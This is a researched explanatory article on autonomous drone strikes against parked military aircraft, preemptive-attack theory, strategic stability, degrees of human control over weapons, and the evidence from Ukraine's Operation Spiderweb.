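# Autonomous drone strikes on military assets and human decision time in preemptive attacks

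## Preemption, strategic stability and human control of weapons

Armed forces now use cheap drones to attack targets worth far more than the drones themselves, such as bombers parked on airfields, and software is taking over more of the work of finding, choosing and hitting those targets. In a crisis between two armed states, this could encourage a preemptive attack. A government that could lose its most valuable forces to a quick, cheap attack runs a risk every hour it waits. If its rival's forces are just as exposed, striking first may seem safer, and the rival's government can reason the same way. Whether drones create this pressure depends on how much they can destroy and on what the victim could still do afterwards. Much of the vocabulary used in this debate dates from the Cold War, when the weapons in question were nuclear missiles.

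### Preemptive and preventive attack

A *preemptive attack* is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a threat that the attacker expects later. *Striking First* (2006), a report by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. A preempting state would rather strike first than be struck first, while a preventing state would rather fight now than later, under worse conditions.

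The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War of June 1967, which opened with an attack on airfields. In mid-May Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, demanded that United Nations peacekeepers leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel mobilised and spent about three weeks on diplomacy. Its prime minister, Levi Eshkol, believed that the first five minutes of a war would be decisive and that the outcome would depend on who hit the other's airfields first. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and then most of Syria's.

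RAND calls the 1967 Six-Day War arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century, but that label depends on Israel's leaders having believed that Egypt was about to attack. A historian whom RAND quotes reports general agreement that President Nasser of Egypt neither wanted nor planned a war, so a state can act preemptively against an attack its opponent never planned. Israel's military gain also faded sooner than the scale of its victory suggested. By October 1968, Soviet supplies had left Egypt's forces better equipped than when the war began.

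Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, is a classic preventive attack. No Iraqi strike was imminent; Israel feared what Iraq might do once it had nuclear weapons. But prevention and preemption can overlap. RAND points out that Israel saw Osirak as a distant threat that it could stop only by striking at once, because the opportunity was closing. Such time pressure is usually a feature of preemption.

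Under international law, as RAND reads it, a truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence and a preventive one usually does not, which gives governments a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive. The US and British governments described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, though Iraq was not poised to attack. The US Defense Department's dictionary, in the 2004 edition that RAND cites, used a much narrower definition that required "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack. RAND finds that too narrow for analysis, which is reasonable because leaders in a crisis rarely have such evidence, and the hard cases are the ones where they act without it.

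Strikes during a war differ from preemptive attacks that start one. RAND uses the term *operational preemption* for hitting an enemy's forces during a conflict before they can carry out their next attack. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, more than three years into a full-scale war, fits this definition. The attack is good evidence of what drones can do to parked aircraft, but much weaker evidence of whether a state at peace would use drones to start a war.

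According to RAND, attacking early becomes more appealing as the enemy's attack seems more certain and as the *first-strike advantage* grows. This advantage is how much better a state expects to fare by attacking first than by being attacked first, and it is the factor that cheap drones mainly affect. However, a state may hold back even when striking first would help it militarily. In October 1973, a trusted source warned Israel that Egypt and Syria would attack that same day, but Israel did not strike first because doing so would have lost it American support.

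### First strikes, second strikes and stability

In nuclear strategy, a *first strike* is an opening attack. Strategists most fear a disarming first strike, which would destroy so much of the enemy's nuclear force that little remained to retaliate with. A *second-strike force* consists of the weapons, usually nuclear, that would survive such an attack and could be used to retaliate. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a state that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate devastatingly deters its enemy, which has nothing to gain by striking. This is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and trucks, which an attacker must first find.

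*Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms control at the end of the Cold War, describes counterforce-capable weapons as those that can destroy the other side's nuclear forces. Such weapons need not be nuclear themselves. For example, a drone carrying a few kilograms of conventional explosive could burn a parked nuclear bomber.

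*Strategic stability*, in its narrow sense, is the condition in which neither side has an incentive to launch a disarming first strike. The superpowers wrote this sense into a declaration of June 1990, the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), which promised agreements to "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". Other people mean much more by the term. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three usages that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner distinguished:

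- no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (*crisis stability*) and none to build up a nuclear force (*arms race stability*);
- no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- a region or a world in which states live in peace and harmony.

Governments switch between narrower and broader meanings of "strategic stability". Acton finds that American officials use the narrow meaning fairly consistently, while Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has also included imbalances in conventional armies.

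Acton would define the term more narrowly still, calling a relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This definition is attractive because it links crises and arms races to the same fear, acting over different lengths of time. A frightened state might fire within minutes or days. Within hours or days, it might raise its alert level, as the United States did in August 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast and American commanders dispersed aircraft from five bomber bases. Over months, it might move weapons, as the Soviet Union did in 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan. Over years, it might build more weapons.

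Dispersal is the most relevant of these reactions for air bases. It makes aircraft harder to destroy but can also alarm a rival who sees bombers leaving their usual airfields.

None of these terms was coined with drones in mind. Acton recounts that early in the Cold War, only a nuclear attack could plausibly destroy a nuclear force. By 2013 he argued that any full account had to include conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces or a state's ability to operate them. He was thinking of cruise missiles and gliding hypersonic weapons. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* adds swarms of long-range autonomous aircraft, which together with AI-enabled surveillance could put even mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk". The cautious wording seems right. The *Introduction* also acknowledges that new technology could steady a crisis,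 for instance when satellites give leaders more time to understand what is happening.

An old objection to the idea of strategic stability is that wars start for political reasons, and seldom because one side's bombers were vulnerable to attack. Acton accepts this, but replies that once relations have broken down, it still matters whether either side feels pressed to shoot first. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist who set out the theory in 1960, claimed no more than that. But Francis Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, sees contradictions both in Schelling's work and in the use of the term to describe American strategy. The roundtable's *Introduction* cites his point that the United States never fully accepted that enemy nuclear weapons should deter it, and that it planned for wars it could win. The narrow sense of the term still describes pressure in a crisis, but it is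 a poor guide to what governments wanted.

### The steps of an attack

An attack on a military target follows a series of steps that soldiers often call the kill chain. Software can help with every step, though much more with some than with others. The table uses a parked bomber as the example target.

| Step | What it involves | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice that aircraft stand on a particular airfield | Sift satellite and drone images for likely targets |
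| Identify | Tell a bomber from a transport aircraft or a decoy | Compare what a camera sees with known types |
| Track | Make sure the bomber has not moved since the last image | Follow an object from one image to the next |
| Decide | Judge whether to attack, and which aircraft to hit | Rank targets and offer options; in some weapons, choose the target |
| Strike | Fly to the target and hit it | Navigate, and steer the final approach |
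| Assess | Learn whether the bomber is damaged or destroyed | Compare images from before and after |

The middle of this list is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 U.S. government paper that lists identification, tracking, selection and engagement as functions that weapons can automate.

A preemptive attack involves two decisions. A national leader decides whether to attack another country, and a person or a machine then chooses which aircraft on which airfield to hit. Software aboard a drone can make only the second decision. It might pick one bomber out of twenty, but it doesn't order the launch. Software in a headquarters is closer to the leader's decision because it affects what commanders know and how soon. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to bring commanders better information faster, and insisted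 that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

Automating one step of a strike does not automate the others. *Terminal guidance*, the steering in the last part of a flight, causes the most confusion about this. A pilot can pick a target on a screen and let software steer the drone for the final seconds. A person has still chosen the target, even though nobody is steering when the drone hits it.

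### Degrees of human control

Weapons are usually classified by what a person still does. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, sets out three standard degrees of autonomy, following the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous and includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target a person picked. The operator may select a specific group of targets, so one human decision can cover many strikes.

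With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The operator's ability to intervene depends on having enough time and a working radio link. An operator who has two seconds to object, or whose signal the enemy is jamming, has little practical ability to stop the weapon.

In the simplest sense, an *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This leaves humans *out of the loop* after activation, though people still design the weapon, set its limits and send it out.

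These degrees describe the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication, so a crude device can be fully autonomous while a very sophisticated one can require a person's approval every time.

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether to include those supervised by a human. The Pentagon's definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, while the Congressional Research Service treats supervised weapons as a separate class. An American official and a campaigner for a ban could therefore both say "autonomous weapon" but disagree about whether a human is supervising it. There is no internationally agreed definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, regards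 the lack of a shared meaning as a critical gap as the Pentagon brings AI into its weapons.

A person can also be in the loop and have little left to decide. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a live communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The launch still depended on that official, but he would have had to act on the system's indication that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were gone.

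American policy may be moving along this scale. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 says that humans currently initiate actions, but anticipates systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, since the official was describing present practice. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of the same story on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 wording may therefore already have changed.

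### The kinds of drone that matter here

Small quadcopters are battery-powered drones with four rotors, similar to the ones hobbyists fly. They can hover, turn in place and hit a chosen spot on an aircraft. Most carry no more than a few kilograms and fly for well under an hour, so the attacker has to get them near the target before launch.

A *one-way attack drone* is an uncrewed aircraft that is destroyed when it hits its target. The term includes a quadcopter carrying an explosive charge, but it more often refers to long-range fixed-wing types, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136. These can fly many hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that someone entered before take-off, but they are slow. At roughly 180 kilometres an hour, a drone launched from 900 kilometres away takes about five hours to arrive. A quadcopter released beside an airfield takes minutes, and this difference in flight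 time matters more to the defender than any difference in software.

*Reusable combat aircraft*, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, fire missiles or drop bombs, then fly home. They carry more, cost far more and need somewhere to land, which puts them on the same exposed airfields as the bombers.

A *loitering munition* circles over an area until a target appears and then dives into it. Like a one-way drone, it is destroyed in the attack, but it can be launched before anyone knows exactly where the target is. The best-known example is Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. Its manufacturer, IAI, describes it as fully autonomous, and some analysts count it as a lethal autonomous weapon, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service paper, which lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers. However, the Harpy's task is easy to automate because a simple receiver can home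 in on the signal from a working radar. To pick out a parked bomber, which transmits nothing, a drone without a pilot has to recognise it by sight.

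## How a drone can find and hit a target without a pilot

A drone that attacks without a pilot has to work out where it is, detect objects, identify them, choose one and steer into it. If it flies with others, their targets also have to be coordinated so that they don't all hit the same aircraft. Engineers build these functions separately and add them one at a time, so a drone may perform one well and lack another.

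*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the most detailed public account of how the functions perform in combat. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers, who have an interest in reporting good results. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote it, once advised the Ukrainian government, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

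### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. The enemy jams the drone by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video, control of the drone, or both.

CSIS reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, the distance over which a pilot makes the last corrections. Larger transmitters cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official said jamming was the main reason FPV drones were missing more often, the Christian Science Monitor reported.

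A jammer can only cut a link that the drone depends on. If the drone carries everything it needs on board, the defender has to shoot it down, block its path or fool its sensors instead. Better jamming therefore makes autonomy more valuable. Experts interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, call jamming one of the main drivers of autonomy.

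Some ways to get a drone through jamming are very simple. The VGI-9, a targeting system widely used on Ukrainian drones, has a mode that just holds height, speed and direction and doesn't require the drone to recognise anything. The drone flies straight through the jammed area, and the pilot takes over again on the far side.

Cutting the link has a disadvantage for the attacker too, because nobody can correct the drone or call it back. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of military technology, points out in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that such a drone can base its strike decisions only on the data stored on it. On a fast-changing battlefield, those data may be out of date before the drone arrives.

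### Navigating without satellite signals

A drone normally gets its position from satellite signals such as GPS, which an enemy can jam or fake. The usual substitute is a camera. Software can compare each image with the one before and calculate from the shift how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up over a long flight, so the software may also match the view below against stored pictures or maps. Wilson and Donnelly explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper, that landmarks such as mountains and buildings can be used for this matching. Some aircraft add radar or laser measurements. The autopilot uses the resulting position estimate to set a course.

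All of this depends on the camera seeing features on the ground. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its visual navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera saw too little ground detail from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog, darkness, open water and fresh snow cause problems for the same reason, and an old map can produce a false match.

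Mistakes are more serious when a drone flies a long way on its own. One of UNN's experts gives the example of a drone sent 200 kilometres, where an error on the way could lead it to threaten friendly troops or civilians. This is one of his reasons for thinking that operators will remain necessary in the short and medium term.

### Recognising an object

Recognition software locates an object in the picture from an ordinary or heat-sensing camera, labels it (as a tank or a lorry, say) and scores how well the label fits. The software learned these labels from large numbers of example images. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that the machine compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

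According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems once recognised targets from about 300 metres. By early 2025, they recognised them from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

Someone has to set the score above which the drone treats an object as a target. Raising this threshold makes the drone miss more real targets, while lowering it makes the drone attack more of the wrong things. The setting matters most where real targets are rare. Suppose that software correctly flags 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of farm vehicles. Over countryside with 5 tanks and 500 farm vehicles, it would flag four or five tanks and about five farm vehicles, so roughly half of the objects it identified as tanks would be harmless.

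Real error rates also change with the surroundings. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 earlier studies, calls such systems "brittle", meaning that they can fail at tasks only slightly different from those they trained for. Andreas Hellander, head of the Swedish software company Scaleout Systems, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will work poorly in a city. The remedy is more training examples, but these are hard to get. Software that recognises enemy drones needs thousands of images in different light, weather and viewing angles, and armies often consider such footage too sensitive to share, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

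Another limit is that the chips on cheap drones cannot run large models, so Ukrainian companies train small ones on small sets of images. Engineers can retrain a small model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage, but until they do, the drone relies on images of the old camouflage.

Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery to exploit these weaknesses. CSIS credits AI with seeing through decoys that deceive the human eye, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for recognition software. Both statements can be true if the software handles familiar decoys well and new ones badly, which would explain why developers keep retraining it. Fog, rain, snow and dense towns also degrade recognition, and so can patterns printed on a vehicle. Wilson and Donnelly say such patterns may make software miss a tank or mistake it for a rock or a civilian vehicle.

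Manufacturers' claims deserve particular caution. Kalashnikov, the Russian arms maker, advertises that its KUB loitering munition has AI that identifies targets by sight and could increase the area covered in one flight sixtyfold. Wilson and Donnelly, relying on earlier research, find that the KUB's technical documents suggest something closer to an ordinary satellite-guided weapon that locks on to a patch of contrast.

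### Ranking several objects

Once the software has labelled several objects, it ranks them using their positions and the priorities that people set before the flight.

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small drone searched a snow-covered range at Karlskoga, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone came from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and Hellander's company supplied the software. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

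People set the mission and its limits in advance, including a map that a person had drawn, and pressed a button to begin, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the company's own description, says that the software chose according to "mission requirements", so its users determined which targets counted as valuable. Within those limits, the drone selected and attacked a target with no further human action, which makes it an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

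The test is weaker evidence of how the drone would perform in war. TechRadar notes that the drone had a working data connection throughout, though Tom's Hardware reports that it did not need one. Scaleout later cut a connection on purpose in a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, and the recognition software kept running offline, but it was running on a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. Neither outlet reports how many earlier runs failed or whether the range at Karlskoga had any decoys. As of Tom's Hardware's report, no armed force had officially ordered the system through NATO or used it in combat.

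Armies build decoys to look like their most valuable equipment, so software that ranks targets by type will tend to put a decoy first if it mistakes it for the real thing. A list of preferred types also leaves out circumstances, so software that goes by type alone will prefer a burnt-out air-defence launcher to a working lorry if the wreck still looks like a launcher. In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian front-line software did basic recognition and tracking but did not yet recommend targets from on board the drone.

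### Steering in the last seconds

Terminal guidance is the function with the most combat evidence. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, the software follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and uses its movements to correct the drone's course. CSIS saw a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in which the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving lorry and the software took over. The Kyiv Independent likens the technique to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years.

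Target lock defeats short-range jamming because the pilot can lock on from outside the jammed zone. At 70 kilometres an hour, the drone can then cover 300 metres in about 15 seconds without pilot input.

The software may lose its target in shadow or behind trees, a problem The Fourth Law has worked on. Its precision is also limited. Operators expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank but may miss its weakest part. If the pilot has locked on to a decoy, the software will steer the drone into it.

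Several people have put figures on the improvement.

| Who made the claim | Hit rate without the software | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024, reported by the Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |
| CSIS, March 2025, from interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, in the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% (preliminary, one brigade) |

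These figures agree closely, but their agreement may be weak evidence. One is a forecast, another comes from the man who sells the product, and CSIS's numbers summarise interviews with people who included drone makers, Azhnyuk among them. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators in the CSIS study put the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent. A rise to 70 or 80 per cent would multiply that rate by roughly 1.5 to 2.5, well short of the three- or fourfold improvement that CSIS reports overall. A large benefit still seems likely. Interviewees also told CSIS that units needed one or two drones per target where they had needed eight or nine. The arithmetic supports this, since one hit takes about eight attempts on average at a hit rate of 12 per cent, and between one and two at 75 per cent.

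Ordinary pilots benefit most. Training on drones with such functions can take between half an hour and a day, so an army can train many more pilots. Few drones had the software at first. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about one for every 200 it built.

### Dividing targets among several drones

Drones attacking as a group need to divide the targets among themselves. Each drone shares its position and what it sees, and software decides which drone attacks which target and in what order. The drones exchange this information by radio, so they again depend on a link that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. If jamming interrupts their messages, two drones may attack the same vehicle while another vehicle escapes. A drone that misidentifies a target can also pass the error to the rest.

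Accounts disagree about how far drone swarming has advanced in Ukraine. In March 2025, CSIS wrote that swarming was still at the stage of small experiments and that no one had yet developed full swarms, in which drones communicate, decide and adapt together. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls self-coordinating swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine and describes small groups running software from the company Swarmer, which determines which drone attacks first and when. The accounts disagree partly because the article counts a few drones that coordinate their order of attack as a swarm, while CSIS's definition of a full swarm requires much more.

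Tests elsewhere have also been small. Auterion, a drone software company, says that one operator in Florida directed three armed drones against three targets at once on 13 January 2026, which it calls a world first (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*). In California, the start-up Scout AI let software do more of the planning. TechSpot reports that a person entered a command, a large AI model divided the mission among smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones, and the system found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

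In a military trial on Salisbury Plain in England, drone swarms that Australian, American and British soldiers had programmed picked out targets among woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) focuses on a more basic achievement of the same trial, getting different machines to work together.

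An attack with many drones is not necessarily autonomous. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control.

### What Ukrainian drones now do alone

In mid-2025, the common understanding was that a pilot chose the target and software helped the drone reach it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and adapt the software to new conditions.

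Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them on to military targets as they find them (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). He added that the software had been trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

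If the Hornet works as Brown describes and nobody approves each strike, it is an autonomous weapon, because the operator chooses only the area and the drone chooses the target. Brown's account does not make clear whether an operator can still approve or veto individual attacks. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones has not yet arrived. This could be true even if some drones already choose their own targets on some missions. UNN's expert considers it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, yet he describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies the target independently. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call such missions. There is little public evidence of how often they happen or how often the drones hit the wrong target.

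Weapons that find their own targets are older than this war. Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars, has been in service since the 1990s. A case from Libya is more disputed. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020, and described the weapon as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anybody while doing so.

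### Why parked aircraft are easier targets

Large parked aircraft are easier targets in many of these respects. An airfield does not move, and anyone with satellite images can find it, so planners can set the destination before launch and the drone does not have to search a region for a target. Launching from nearby also leaves navigation errors little time to build up.

A stationary target, such as a parked bomber, is much easier to hit than a moving one. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the signal between pilot and drone, and in that time a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. A bomber is also bigger than a tank. The wings of a Russian Tu-95 span about 50 metres, while a tank is less than 4 metres wide. A drone that is off by a metre or two would miss a tank's weak spot but still hit the bomber, although the damage from a small charge depends on where it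 lands.

Parked bombers are also easier to recognize. A bomber on open concrete has a distinctive outline, no trees cover it, and few harmless objects on an airfield resemble it. False alarms would be much rarer than in the farm vehicle example, where they far outnumbered the real tanks. Photographs of most bomber types are plentiful, so developers need not wait for secret combat footage. Planners may not need swarm software to divide up the targets either, since they can assign the bombers to drones before launch if they trust that none of the bombers will move. This helps to explain why Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bombers could rely on remote pilots, with software as a backup for lost links, by Ukraine's account.

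If a bomber has flown to another base since the last satellite pass, the drone will arrive over empty concrete, and if the bomber is inside a closed shelter, the drone's camera cannot see it. Decoys can still fool the software at an airfield, and fog can still block the camera's view. A picture shows an aircraft's shape but rarely its condition, so the software may choose a bomber that has not flown for years over the one beside it that is ready to take off.

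## Drone attacks on air bases since 2025

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the country's domestic intelligence agency, released 117 small quadcopters from lorries near Russian bomber bases. The drones destroyed about a dozen aircraft, nearly all of them bombers that Russia can no longer build, and reached an airfield more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Since then, Israel has launched drones from inside Iran, Iran has attacked American bases in the Gulf with missiles and drones, and unidentified drones have flown over a bomber base in Louisiana. Only Spiderweb has left enough public evidence to examine in detail, and human pilots seem to have done most of the flying in that attack. People nonetheless often cite these events together as evidence that cheap autonomous machines can now surprise an air force.

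### Getting the drones to the airfields

Russia's bombers fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from beyond the reach of Ukraine's air defences. In autumn 2023, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called Vasyl Maliuk, head of the SBU security service, and Ukraine decided to attack the bombers on the ground. This account comes from *Ukrainian operation "Spiderweb" could have failed at the last minute*, the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

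Ukraine already had long-range drones that could reach some of these bases, but Russian air defences were stopping more and more of them. Ukrainian military sources confirmed this to Federico Borsari, who analysed the operation for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). A quadcopter released beside the airfield avoids most of those defences, but someone has to transport it there first.

Operation Spiderweb took about 18 months to prepare. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which could be opened by remote control. Russian lorry drivers transported the cabins without knowing what was inside. An earlier plan would have had agents release drones from secluded places near the airfields, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises an investigation into the operation. The SBU and Zelenskyy dropped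 that plan because they thought it would do too little damage.

The operation came close to failing several times. The SBU had meant to attack by 9 May, Russia's Victory Day, but some of the drivers got drunk over the spring holidays, which delayed the attack. The lorries left Chelyabinsk between 23 and 26 May. On the road, the roof came off one cabin and the driver found the drones. He rang his employer, who was secretly working for the SBU, and accepted the explanation that hunters would use the drones to track animals.

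Another lorry, bound for the Ukrainka base in Russia's Far East, caught fire on the highway and exploded. Meduza's *Kyiv's patsies* (2025) reports that the driver, Vasily Pytikov, died. According to Nasha Niva, the presumed cause was a short circuit.

In the Security Service of Ukraine's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, Maliuk says that 150 drones reached Russia, 33 more than took off. If each of the five lorries carried about 30 drones, the burnt lorry would account for most of the difference.

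At five o'clock on the morning of the attack, the pilots reported to a control point in Kyiv and gave up their phones. They learned their targets only then. They controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. One lorry had stopped about 7 kilometres from Belaya, a base in Siberia, and a drone flying at 70 kilometres an hour covers that distance in six minutes. Borsari thinks this short distance made the air defences useless. Bystanders near one of the lorries threw stones at the drones as they rose.

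### How many aircraft the drones hit

Ukraine has kept its count of aircraft hit at about 41 but greatly reduced its claim about how many were destroyed. On the evening of the attack, Zelenskyy spoke of depriving Russia of "over forty units" of strategic aviation (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claimed 41 hits and said that most of the aircraft were beyond repair. An official SBU report (2025) uses both "hit" and "destroyed" for the same 41. By December 2025, according to Nasha Niva, the SBU's estimate was 41 aircraft damaged, at least ten of them irreversibly.

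Most outside estimates are lower than Ukraine's. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports the American estimate, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports one from NATO. The most careful public count is in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Janes matched the SBU's videos to aircraft visible in satellite images from before and after the attack. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gives separate figures for satellite images and drone footage. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied that Russia had lost any aircraft, saying in Reuters' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025) that they were only damaged and that Russia would restore them.

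| Who made the estimate | Destroyed | Hit or damaged, including those destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, June 2025 | "Most" of the 41 | 41 |
| SBU, December 2025, reported by Nasha Niva | At least 10 | 41 |
| US officials, reported by Reuters | About 10 | Up to 20 |
| NATO, reported by Novaya Gazeta Europe | 10–13 | About 50 (the destroyed aircraft and another 40 damaged) |
| Janes | 12 | 14, and possibly 8 more |
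| The Insider | 15 (satellite images) | Up to 23 (drone footage) |
| Sergei Ryabkov, reported by Reuters | None | No number given |

Estimates of the number of aircraft destroyed are fairly close because a large aircraft that burns out leaves wreckage and scorched concrete that a satellite can photograph. The Associated Press identified seven wrecks at Belaya, three Tu-95s and four Tu-22Ms (*Satellite photos show destroyed bombers at a Russian air base*, 2025). Janes identified four Tu-95s and an An-12 transport at Olenya, a base in the Arctic. The two counts add up to Janes's total of 12. The photographs also rule out Ryabkov's version.

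The number of hits is much harder to check. A small charge can puncture a wing or wreck the electronics without leaving a mark visible from orbit, so satellite counts probably miss some damaged aircraft. The drones' own footage stops when they explode, so it can show contact with an aircraft but not the resulting damage, and Janes lists eight aircraft only as possibly damaged. The SBU's explanation for the low outside counts is that Russia quickly swapped damaged aircraft for intact ones to deceive analysts, but this is difficult to test independently.

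Good evidence supports about a dozen aircraft destroyed, but the figure of 41 hit rests mainly on Ukraine's own claim. NATO's figures for damaged and destroyed aircraft add up to more than Ukraine claims to have hit, so NATO's 40 damaged may be Ukraine's total, which already includes the destroyed aircraft. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an otherwise useful early analysis, states as fact that Ukraine "targeted and destroyed more than 40" aircraft, but the images do not support that claim.

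Ukraine launched nearly ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed, even though the targets were large and stationary. This ratio was partly deliberate, since several drones could attack the same bomber.

### What share of the bomber force Ukraine destroyed

Zelenskyy said the drones hit 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers at its air bases. Maliuk gave the same percentage, but only for carriers at the "main" bases. It is unclear how Ukraine calculated this figure, because the 41 aircraft include radar planes, a transport and a tanker type, none of which carry cruise missiles.

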